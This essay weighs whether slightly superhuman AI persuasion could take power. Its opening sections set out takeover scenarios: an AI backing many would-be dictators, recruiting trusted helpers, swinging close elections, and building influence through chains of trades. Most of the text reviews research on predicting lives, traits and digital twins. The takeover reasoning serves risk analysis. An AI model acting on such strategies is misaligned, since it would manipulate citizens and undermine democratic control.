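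*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grants for the sake of argument that an AI might be only a little better than the best human persuaders, and argues that this would be enough to take over a country. The post grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought the market for power was roughly efficient. Just as others have already taken the easy profits in an efficient market, the friend thought, ambitious people have already tried the easy routes to power, and everyone else has learned to block them. In the friend's view, unlike software, which stays broken until someone repairs it, a society notices when something strange is happening and pushes back.

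The author replies that Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon each took over a large state despite that competition. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, and Stalin got an atomic bomb that way. An AI could pick an ambitious human and help them do the same.

These examples show that seizing a state does not require superhuman persuasion, because humans have done it. But the conclusion about AI also depends on the premise that a slightly better persuader could bring about such a seizure on purpose, and not merely benefit from one when the conditions happened to be right.

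The post supports that premise by pointing out that Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years in advance, and that dictators openly hunger for power in a way few other people do. But it concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, so luck may still have determined which ones succeeded. Lenin himself failed for years until he got his chance during a war.

The author's best answer is that an AI could make many attempts. It could back many people at once, drop those who made no progress, and wait for a crisis or help to cause one. If it backed 100 people and each had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But their chances would not be independent if all 100 were in the same stable country, because whatever stopped one would probably stop the rest. More attempts also increase the risk of exposure. If each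 of the 100 had an independent 1% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance that at least one would expose it is also about 63%.

Another commenter imagines a less dramatic scenario, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI attracts a handful of talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. They trust it, and through it they trust one another, so they coordinate unusually well on its behalf. The AI would not have to win over anyone hostile. But the commenter admits that most people who have become attached to chatbots have not been the security experts and engineers such a plan would need.

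### Close contests and the owner of the assistant

A small advantage in persuasion can matter even in a country without a dictator. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. An assistant that talked with ten million voters and changed the minds of one in a thousand would shift 10,000 votes. The company or government that controlled the assistant would have this advantage without having to persuade anyone to grant it.

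Many other things could also have changed the result in Florida, including the weather and the ballot design. Someone who can tip a close election still can't choose who wins elections in general, because most are not that close and nobody knows for certain which ones will be. The advantage is worth more to someone who can use it everywhere, year after year. Suppose a party has a 54% chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent contests. Its chance of winning more than half of them is about 76% if there are 100 contests, and over 99% if there are 1,000. Real contests are not independent, so the true figures would be lower, but an advantage too small to notice in one race can still decide who controls a legislature.

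Small gains can also compound. When Lyndon Johnson became the Democratic leader in the US Senate, the post carried almost no formal power. He found out what each senator wanted and arranged trades among them, starting with the 203 seats on Senate committees. Many senators disliked him, but they owed him favors for the assignments they preferred. An AI could arrange such trades among millions of people, using what it gained from each trade to find the next.

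Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover this case, because nobody in the chain has to act against their own interest. Each person gets something they want. Anyone who refuses loses that benefit and does almost nothing to stop the AI's rise, because everyone else keeps trading.

One good reply is that other people would have AIs too. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects that if AI made everyone a better persuader, more people would compete for power, which would end up more evenly spread. This seems right if rival assistants are about equally good and popular, but wrong if a few owners keep the best ones for themselves.

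Governments have always relied on advisers who know more than they do and have aims of their own. Generals exaggerate the threats they specialise in, politicians learn to allow for it, and democracies have survived. But a biased general is only one of several advisers, whereas a single widely used assistant could give the same slanted advice to the minister, the minister's critics and the journalists who cover them both.

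Five questions divide the people who expect almost unlimited control, those who expect a low ceiling, and those who think a small advantage is enough:

- **How much of a life is chance?** The more that depends on events nobody could have known about beforehand, the less any intelligence can gain by studying a person.
- **How much of a mind can be read?** Someone who wants to steer people one by one has to learn what moves each of them, from the records they leave or from talking to them.
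- **Can anyone foresee or steer collective outcomes?** Believers in small advantages need only the steering, and only some of the time.
- **How large are the effects of persuasion, and how long do they last?** A shift of two percentage points that fades within a week could still win an election if it came in the final days, but it could not build a cult.
- **Do people adapt?** If they learn to discount each new method as fast as persuaders invent it, an early lead may not be worth much for long.

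## How predictable is an individual life?

In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict the same six facts about the same American families. The data came from a long-running survey of children born in large cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave every team 12,942 variables from those years, covering 4,242 families, and the six facts for half the families when the child was fifteen. The teams had to predict them for the other half. Because so many teams used the same data, one team's choice of method could not explain poor results across all of them.

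Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that no team predicted any of the six outcomes accurately. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship (hunger, unpaid bills and similar troubles) and 0.19 for the child's school grades. It was 0.06 for the child's grit (perseverance), 0.05 for both eviction and whether the child's main carer took job training, and 0.03 for whether the carer was laid off. Even an R² of 0.19 means that the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would have been if the average grade had been predicted for every child.

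A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the teams. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born. The fourth was the same outcome, or a similar one, measured when the child was nine.

The teams used various methods but made much the same predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The teams also failed on the same families, usually those with unusual results, such as children with very high or very low grades. Averaging the predictions therefore helped little. This suggests that the survey lacked the information needed to pick out those families, but the teams might also have missed the same patterns because they all had only 2,121 families to learn from.

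### Hundreds of outcomes

Those six outcomes might have been unrepresentative, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes when the children were fifteen, from school suspensions to household income. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, picked the best, and tested it on families that hadn't been used to choose it. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

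They also compared each chosen model with a formula that used only one automatically selected variable. The median gain in R² over that formula was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the gain was only 0.06. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies by other researchers in which a single variable, or only facts about a neighbourhood or district, predicted about as well as more complex models.

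Most of the predictable outcomes change slowly. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent. It was 0.62 for the child's height, 0.59 for body mass index and 0.53 for household income. For income, one variable did as well as the best of the thousands of models. For height, Cantrell and colleagues matched the best model's 0.62 with a formula that used only the child's sex and height at nine. Complex methods had looked successful for height because the best model scored 0.29 higher than a formula that used only sex.

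Parents were easier to predict than their children, with a median R² of 0.11 for facts about a parent alone and 0.02 for facts about the child alone. Scores that combined several answers were easier to predict than single answers (0.06 against 0.02), probably because accidents that affect one answer partly cancel out when the answers are combined. So a forecaster should find it easier to predict whether a teenager generally struggles at school than whether she fails history.

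Cantrell and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. They used one survey, standard methods not tailored to each outcome, and a gap of six years between the last predictor and the outcome. They did not test newer tools such as TabPFN, a model already trained on many other tables of data. In one respect their test was easier than real forecasting, because the models were trained on children of the same age as those whose outcomes they had to predict. A real forecaster has to use data from an older generation and assume that the patterns still hold.

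### Who will have a child?

These scores don't show how much better a perfect forecaster could do with the same facts. The PreFer contest (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) came closer to an answer because its organisers also estimated a ceiling on performance. In 2024, 147 researchers used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child in the next three years. Some used a survey in which 1,382 people had known outcomes. Others used government registers covering about 6 million people, which recorded their jobs, income, housing and education, and each person's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates.

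Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means the model predicted every birth and had no false alarms. The best survey model had 91% precision and 66% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had 55% precision and 64% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.59.

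The gap between these two scores exaggerates the survey's advantage, partly because a high F1 is easier to get when the event is common. In the survey group 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. Predicting a child for everybody would score 0.36 in the survey group and only 0.26 in the registers. When Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for the people the survey model learned from, its score fell to 0.68. When they also removed some of the parents from the test group to make births as rare as in the registers, it fell to 0.63. These scores are also imprecise, because the original test group had only 395 people.

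Still, when both models predicted the same group of survey members, the survey model had the smaller squared error, even though the registers covered thousands of times as many people. Its main advantage was a survey question about whether people intended to have a child, and when. A formula using only the answer to that question scored 0.64, and most of the teams' survey models failed to beat it. The registers did contain some useful extra information, since adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who appeared in both.

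### Simulating the part that is chance

To estimate the upper limit on how well births can be predicted, Sivak and colleagues built an artificial population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance affected who had a child. They copied the first three from real women in the survey. Every simulated woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive each month. The simulation drew her monthly chance of conceiving, and the age at which she would become infertile, from ranges observed in medical research. If she conceived, her age and another random draw determined whether the pregnancy ended in a birth.

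Women without partners had no children in the simulation. Women who had a partner but did not want a child had one only if contraception failed, which the computer decided at random. The researchers then trained a simple model on age, partnership and intentions and tested it on other simulated people. These inputs included everything that affected the outcome except the random draws, so the model's F1 score was the highest any model could be expected to reach.

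The ceiling on predictability depends on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of those result from not using contraception, which a forecaster might be able to predict. Sivak and colleagues therefore tried shares from 1% to 17%.

| Forecast | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
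| Formula using only stated intentions | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model in the contest | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ceiling if 17% of births follow contraceptive failure | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Ceiling if 1% do | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The register ceilings can be reconstructed from recall and precision. If 17% of births come from random contraceptive failures, nobody can predict those births, so recall cannot exceed 83%. The published figures imply a precision of about 94%, because a few couples who try for three years have no child. The maximum F1 is then 2 × 0.94 × 0.83 ÷ (0.94 + 0.83), or 0.88. If only 1% of births come from such failures, recall can reach 99% and the maximum F1 rises to 0.96.

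The gap between 0.76 and 0.86 or more shows that luck in conception and pregnancy cannot explain all the errors of the best survey model. But a better forecaster might not be able to close the gap, because nobody in the simulation changes their mind, loses a partner or meets a new one, all of which can happen in three years of real life. If a couple splits up in 2022 for reasons nobody could have known in 2020, the simulation counts none of the resulting error as chance. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is probably too high for reasons like this.

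The ceiling would be higher for a clinic that had tested couples' fertility and could identify some of those who would try to conceive without success. The gap for the registers is even harder to interpret, because the ceiling applies to a forecaster who knows people's intentions, which the registers don't record. Part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.88 is due to that missing information.

### Would more people or better models help?

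Sivak and colleagues also retrained the best models on samples of different sizes. The register model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey model, and 0.59 when trained on 4 million. Almost all of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. For the survey model, the gains shrank after about 1,000 people.

Since these curves are flat, the contest probably didn't fail for lack of cases. The curves are weaker evidence about methods, because each one tracks a single model with a fixed set of variables, and a model that used more detail might keep improving with data on more people. But two teams tried models designed to read a whole life history, one of them a language model. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which combined many simple decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. The teams had limited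 computing power and used the AI of 2024, so later models might find patterns that all of them missed.

### The Danish evidence for better prediction

The most optimistic result comes from a Danish study, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Its model, life2vec, treats a life as a text in which each job record or hospital visit is a short, dated sentence in an artificial language. The model first learned to fill in missing words in these texts, much as a language model learns from ordinary text. The researchers then trained it to predict which Danes aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

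Life2vec was tested on whether a person would die within four years, not when, although the Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023), describes it as predicting the time of death "with high accuracy". The main measure was a form of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, where guessing scores 0. Life2vec scored 0.41. An older type of neural network scored 0.37, a simple statistical formula 0.15, and life tables, which insurers use to estimate risk from age and sex, 0.06.

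Life2vec's 0.41 is a correlation, while the scores from the Fragile Families Challenge were R². Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, close to the 0.19 for school grades. The conversion is rough because life2vec's score comes from yes-or-no answers, while well-judged probabilities can raise R². The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* also gives an F1 of 0.44, compared with PreFer's 0.59. This comparison puts life2vec at a disadvantage because death in middle age is much rarer than having a child.

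The optimists' better argument is that life2vec improved when researchers added new kinds of information. With basic work records alone, it scored 0.28. Details of people's jobs and employers raised this to 0.32, and adding hospital records to both raised it to 0.41. PreFer's learning curves flattened as researchers added more people, but life2vec kept improving with more facts about each person. Its large lead over the simple formula also suggests that complex models are sometimes worth using.

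It is less clear how much the model itself contributed. Savcisens and colleagues did not compare it with the kind of decision-tree model that won both halves of PreFer, where a version of life2vec was one of the two models that scored 0.57. Life2vec also did poorly at predicting how people would answer ten questions about how outgoing they were, scoring below about 0.25 on all of them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also examined five people who had died despite appearing to be at very low risk. Two had died in accidents, one of a heart attack, and two of cancers that their records gave little reason to expect.

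### Where the missing information lies

Statistics can show that a model missed something without showing what it was. To find out, Lundberg and colleagues, who told Bella's story, interviewed 73 people in 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. To avoid leading questions, the main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

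Bella's father died after the last survey that the teams could use. A smaller accident of timing affected the prediction for a boy called Charles. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and the survey happened to ask about the term when he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out and ended the arrangement, and his grades recovered.

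In other cases, the relevant facts existed early enough to inform the prediction, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, yet Lola's grades averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. The survey had no record of the elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each day, or of the grandparents who let her use their address to enrol in a better school. Hennessey was asked the right question but given too few possible answers. At nine, she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option available. That answer did not reflect their physical fights or the nights when her mother threw her out. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

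The interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions accurate. One boy had a landlord who built him a gym in the basement, and another had a wealthy family in a different state who mentored him. Each fact mattered a great deal to one child but would be missing or irrelevant for almost everyone else. Asking about all such things would also add variables, making the shortage of cases worse. Even if an expert cut the existing 12,942 variables to 1,000 and considered each one only alone and in pairs, there would be 500,500 effects to estimate.

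An AI that could read a family's messages and already knew a lot about people might avoid this problem for Lola and Hennessey. It would not need data on thousands of other children with helpful neighbours to work out that a helpful neighbour was good for Lola. But when Charles was nine, nothing it could read would have revealed which room he would study in six years later.

We cannot tell from the interviews how much of the total error is of each kind. People who know an outcome can nearly always find a reason for it, and some other children must have lost a parent or moved to the basement and still got good grades.

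### What would change the estimate

If a new model reached an F1 of about 0.85 using the original PreFer survey answers and test, that would be evidence against the view that life is mostly chance. It would show that the information had been in the answers all along and that 147 researchers had failed to extract it. Richer records could also provide evidence against that view. If adding hospital files, family messages or the long interviews used to build digital twins (language models that answer as a particular person would) raised the R² for grades from 0.19 to 0.6, then most of what had looked like chance was due to missing information. The records would have to stop at age nine so that the forecaster couldn't see part of the answer.

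If much better models and much richer records together barely improved the scores, that would be evidence against the view that a superior intelligence could foresee most of a life. Testing only one of these improvements would give weaker evidence, because a better model may still lack the necessary facts, and full records on a few hundred families may be too few for a model to learn how those facts relate to outcomes.

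Researchers could also separate the two explanations by changing how far ahead they predict. They could forecast the same children's grades at fifteen from equally detailed records ending at age nine, then twelve, then fourteen. If accuracy rose steeply as the gap shrank, much of the missing information would have arisen after the children turned nine, and no one could have predicted some of it at that point. If accuracy stayed low even with records up to age fourteen, the more likely causes would be poor records, poor models or events in the final months.

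## How much of a mind can be inferred from the data a person leaves?

Later chance events limit any forecast of a person's life, but they matter much less for inferring what the person is like now, including their politics, their temperament and how they would answer a question today. An AI trying to steer people one at a time would need this kind of knowledge, and people leave a good deal of it in their posts, purchases and phone records.

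### Traits from Facebook Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American volunteers who shared the list of pages they had "liked" on Facebook, an average of about 170 each. They condensed each list into at most 100 scores based on which pages the same people tended to like. They then fitted simple formulas to predict each trait from those scores, and tested the formulas on volunteers left out of the fitting.

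When given two people, one from each group, the formulas correctly told African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time, gay from straight men 88% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. Judging one person is harder, because the guesser no longer knows, for instance, that exactly one of two men is gay. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, according to their profiles. If someone used the formula to pick the 43 likeliest gay men out of 1,000, only about 17 of the picks would be right, assuming the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

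For traits that vary by degree, Kosinski and colleagues reported correlations of 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence, and 0.17 to 0.30 for satisfaction with life and the other personality traits. A correlation of 0.43 is an R² of 0.18. Again assuming bell curves, a formula with that correlation would pick the more open of two random people about 64% of the time, since most people are close to the middle. Given one person from the most open tenth and one from the least open tenth, it would be right about 88% of the time. Much of the contrast between "88%" and "0.43" therefore comes from the choice of test.

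*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared personality predictions based on Facebook Likes with the judgments of people who knew the participants. Among 86,220 volunteers, predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' descriptions of their own personalities, while friends' ratings correlated at 0.49. According to Stanford News (2015), the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. Such results alarmed people when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, later promised to target voters by personality.

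The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who had only ten questions to express what they knew. But the computer's judgments also predicted outside facts, such as drug use and physical health, better than the human judgments did, so its lead was probably not just a product of the questionnaire.

Most later results are lower. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises two meta-analyses of personality and social media data. One found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and the other found an average of about 0.3. Income is about as predictable as the easier traits. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.43, using the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans.

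### Language models as judges of character

Researchers had to fit the Likes formulas to data from thousands of people whose traits were already known. A language model can guess a person's traits from their writing without this step. Early attempts were no more accurate than the formulas. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook posts, and of about 0.25 to 0.40 in another study of written text. An experiment reviewed in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.45 when the chatbot held a conversation designed to assess personality. The results were worst when the chatbot merely acted as an assistant, which suggests that an AI learns more about people by asking them questions than by relying on what they happen to reveal.

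Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model far more to read. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The researchers have since rerun the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. It read each transcript and filled in a personality questionnaire as that person would. Its trait scores correlated with the participants' real scores at 0.56, the same figure as for Likes in 2015. The tests differ too much to rank the two methods, but the model's predictions could have been much more accurate, because participants' own scores correlated at 0.86 when they retook the questionnaire two weeks later.

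### Where people go next

Movement looks far more predictable than personality. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, describe an influential study of 45,000 mobile phones. The study divided time into hours and the map into areas of about three square kilometres, and concluded that the best possible method could predict a person's area in the next hour up to 93% of the time.

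That ceiling comes from the entropy of a person's movements, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is once the earlier pattern is known. If H is the entropy, N the number of places the person visits, and Π the highest possible share of correct predictions, then:

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The last term covers the cases where the best guess is wrong and the person could be in any of the other N − 1 places. For someone with 200 places, a ceiling of 93% corresponds to 0.9 bits of uncertainty, about the same as when two places are equally likely.

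Ikanovic and Mollgaard objected that most of this predictability comes from people staying put. They used location data from 604 participants in a study of Danish students. With one-hour steps and squares 1.7 km wide, guessing that a person would not move was right 88.3% of the time, and the upper limit on accuracy was 95.5%. When they considered only where each person would go next, the limit fell to 71.1%. With 200 possible places, that limit corresponds to about 3.1 bits of uncertainty, the same as choosing among eight or nine equally likely places. A simple method that predicted the most common next stop was right 39.8% of the time.

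*Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016), which used data from the same project, found upper limits on prediction accuracy of about 95% for a person's location in the next quarter of an hour and 68% for the next place they would go. The paper's predictions were more accurate with larger map squares and with shorter time steps, which gave people less time to move. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the person had not visited before in the data, which a forecaster who knows only the person's past locations is very unlikely to predict.

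Xu and colleagues describe a study in which the ceiling on predicting a person's location stayed around 90% even when the map distinguished single buildings. People are predictable partly because they spend many hours asleep or at a desk, and a finer map does not change that. Routine makes people easy to find, which matters to a burglar or a secret police force, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do when they have a choice to make. The ceilings for coarser and finer maps both assume that the forecaster sees only past locations, and access to the person's calendar could raise them.

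### Digital twins

A digital twin's task is harder than a personality test's because it has to answer almost any question as one particular person would. Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They divided each twin's accuracy by the consistency of the participant's own answers over two weeks to get its "normalised accuracy". In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) quote figures from an earlier version of the study, in which normalised accuracy was 0.83 for twins built from interviews and 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts.

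In the newer version's raw figures, interview twins matched 69.4% of participants' answers, and twins that also had survey data matched 72.8%. Participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. Always giving the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would match 59.3%, a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The interview therefore closed about half the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency.

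Much of this accuracy came from ordinary inference. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. A full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

A test at Columbia University gave much less favorable results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 participants and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores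 0.833.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the language model a person's 500 answers made its predictions hardly more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 between predicted and actual answers still means an R² of only 0.04. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found that, in this dataset and three others, guessing the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the language model.

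### Across questions and across people

The two studies disagree partly because they calculated correlations differently. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7: "My family matters to me", "Most people can be trusted" and "I enjoy horror films". Ann answers 7, 4 and 2, and Ben answers 6, 5 and 1. A twin that only gives the average answers would give 6.5, 4.5 and 1.5 for both. Across the three questions, its answers correlate with Ann's at 0.97 and with Ben's at 0.98, because nearly everybody cares more about family than about horror films. Yet its answers don't show which of the two is more trusting.

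Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, one question at a time. Park and colleagues mainly calculated them across each person's traits or choices, though they also report correlations across people. For personality, the interview twins scored 0.83 within a person and 0.56 across people. For economic games, in which participants divided or risked real money, the figures were 0.48 and 0.11. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap with several other models.

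Each measure suits a different purpose. A persuader choosing which of five arguments to try first can do well with the average profile, because it shows what usually works. A persuader looking for the one guard in a prison who would take a bribe has to know how people differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about research, that twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which participants differed from the average.

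Twins seem to do better when their data bear directly on the question. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best twins, which could draw on more than 900 answers per person from a German household survey, reached 0.59 across people on questions from the same survey. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that a twin captured far more of people's individual opinions about government policies than of their answers to other questions. They give the example of a person who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro, which no general description of character would reveal.

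Having people talk more about themselves did not improve predictions of their choices in the money games. Digital twins built from interviews had about the same average error as a guess of the average choice (both 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1), while participants came within 0.21 of their own earlier choices. What people said about their values was a poor guide to how they would act when acting on those values cost them money.

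### Can a model know people better than they know themselves?

Test-retest consistency is a useful yardstick, because no one should expect a model to match answers that the person would not give again, but a good model can exceed it. Suppose stable opinions account for 81% of the variation in people's answers and passing noise accounts for the other 19%. If the noise is independent each time, two rounds of answers will correlate at 0.81, the figure psychologists call reliability. Both rounds contain noise, whereas a model that predicted the stable opinions exactly would add none of its own, so its predictions would correlate with either round at the square root of 0.81, or 0.9.

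*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that a language model's ranking of survey questions matched a group of respondents' ranking more closely than another group's did, though it did not test this for individuals. The researchers split their respondents at random into two halves and ranked the questions on a measure related to ideology. The two halves' rankings correlated at only 0.35, while the model's ranking correlated with a half's at 0.47.

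Kosinski and colleagues compared their correlation of 0.43 for openness with a retest correlation of 0.50 and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as a personality test. That is fair, but by the same arithmetic a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.71, so both the Likes and the test fell well short. Similarly, participants in Park and colleagues' study repeated 88.4% of their yes-or-no answers, so someone who knew each person's usual answer could have been right up to about 94% of the time.

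Ahn and colleagues measured how close twins come to the best possible prediction, using data from 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They looked only at how each person's answers differed from the average. Stable differences made up 61.2% of that variation, and the rest changed between the two occasions. The twins accounted for 5.3% of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part.

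Better use of the same records would have helped. An ordinary statistical formula accounted for 15.4%, although, unlike the twins, it could learn from other people's answers to the same questions. The weak Columbia result shows that the twins of that time were bad at telling people apart, and probably that 500 answers on other subjects leave out much of what makes a person's opinions distinctive. It is therefore poor evidence that the limit on prediction is low.

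### What a perfect copy might miss

The 38.8% that changed between the two rounds partly reflects shifts over four weeks in people's moods, how they read a question, and what they think, so it doesn't measure randomness in the brain. A perfect copy of someone's brain, made just before they answered, would share their mood and their reading of the question, so it could predict much of the variation that looks like noise in a retest.

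Even complete data about a person might not predict everything. Neurons are not fully reliable, and the same signal may pass from one to the next on one occasion and fail on another. Asking people the same question twice can't measure how much this affects their answers, because nobody can put a person back into exactly the same state. The effect should depend on how close the decision is. A few misfiring neurons won't change a lifelong death penalty opponent's answer on the subject, but they could change which dessert someone picks when torn between two.

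If nine in ten of a person's choices were firm and the tenth was a true toss-up, a perfect copy of the person would predict 95% of them, however intelligent its user. If half were toss-ups, it would predict 75%. But the toss-ups might be the easiest choices to influence, since a slight push could settle them. Athey and colleagues' estimates for the student aid reminders fit this idea, because the reminders were best aimed at students with a middling chance of filing.

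## Why hits and cascades are hard to predict even with full information

People copy one another, so a few extra listeners in a song's first week may attract more in its second. In this process, called cumulative advantage, early success, deserved or not, brings further success.

### An urn with a simple rule

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, because the first draw adds a second red ball. Two blues are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

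The pattern continues with more draws. Each order of k red and n − k blue draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of k red draws is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 99 draws, each possible number of red draws from 0 to 99 has a 1% chance. In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the forecaster knows the rule exactly.

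But the share soon stops changing much. After 100 draws the urn holds 102 balls, so another ball changes the share by less than one percentage point. If about 60% of the balls are red by then, the final share will be between 50% and 70% roughly 95% of the time.

A forecaster's score therefore depends on when they make the forecast. Before the first draw, the best forecast of the final share is 50%, which has an R² of 0. After n draws, the best forecast is the current share, which has an R² of n/(n + 2), or 0.33 after one draw, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. Later forecasts take no more intelligence than the first, but they score higher because most of the luck that determines the final share has already happened.

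Martin and colleagues use the term "ex-ante prediction" for a forecast made before the process begins, and "peeking" for one that uses early results. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but a studio has to decide which film to make before it has that figure. Many of the studies that report success at predicting viral posts and videos relied on early results, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could have picked the winners in advance.

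### Running history eight times

Unlike balls in an urn, songs and books differ in quality. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book, perhaps because they failed to see how good it was. To find out whether its success depended on luck, we would have to rerun history several times from the day it came out.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar experiment on a website called Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.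 In the first of two experiments the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded songs came first.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that in the first experiment the coefficient was 0.24 among people who could not see the download counts, and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds where people could. In the second experiment it was 0.19 without the counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 with them.

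They measured unpredictability by the average gap between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. To estimate the gap without copying, they repeatedly split the people who saw no download counts into two random halves and compared the halves. In both experiments, the gap between worlds was clearly larger than the gap between halves. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the gap between worlds by about 50%, though an increase that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

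Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without the counts rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. A song's rank, averaged over all eight worlds, correlated at 0.93 between the first and second experiments. A forecaster could therefore have predicted quite well a song's average success over many histories, but a band gets only one history.

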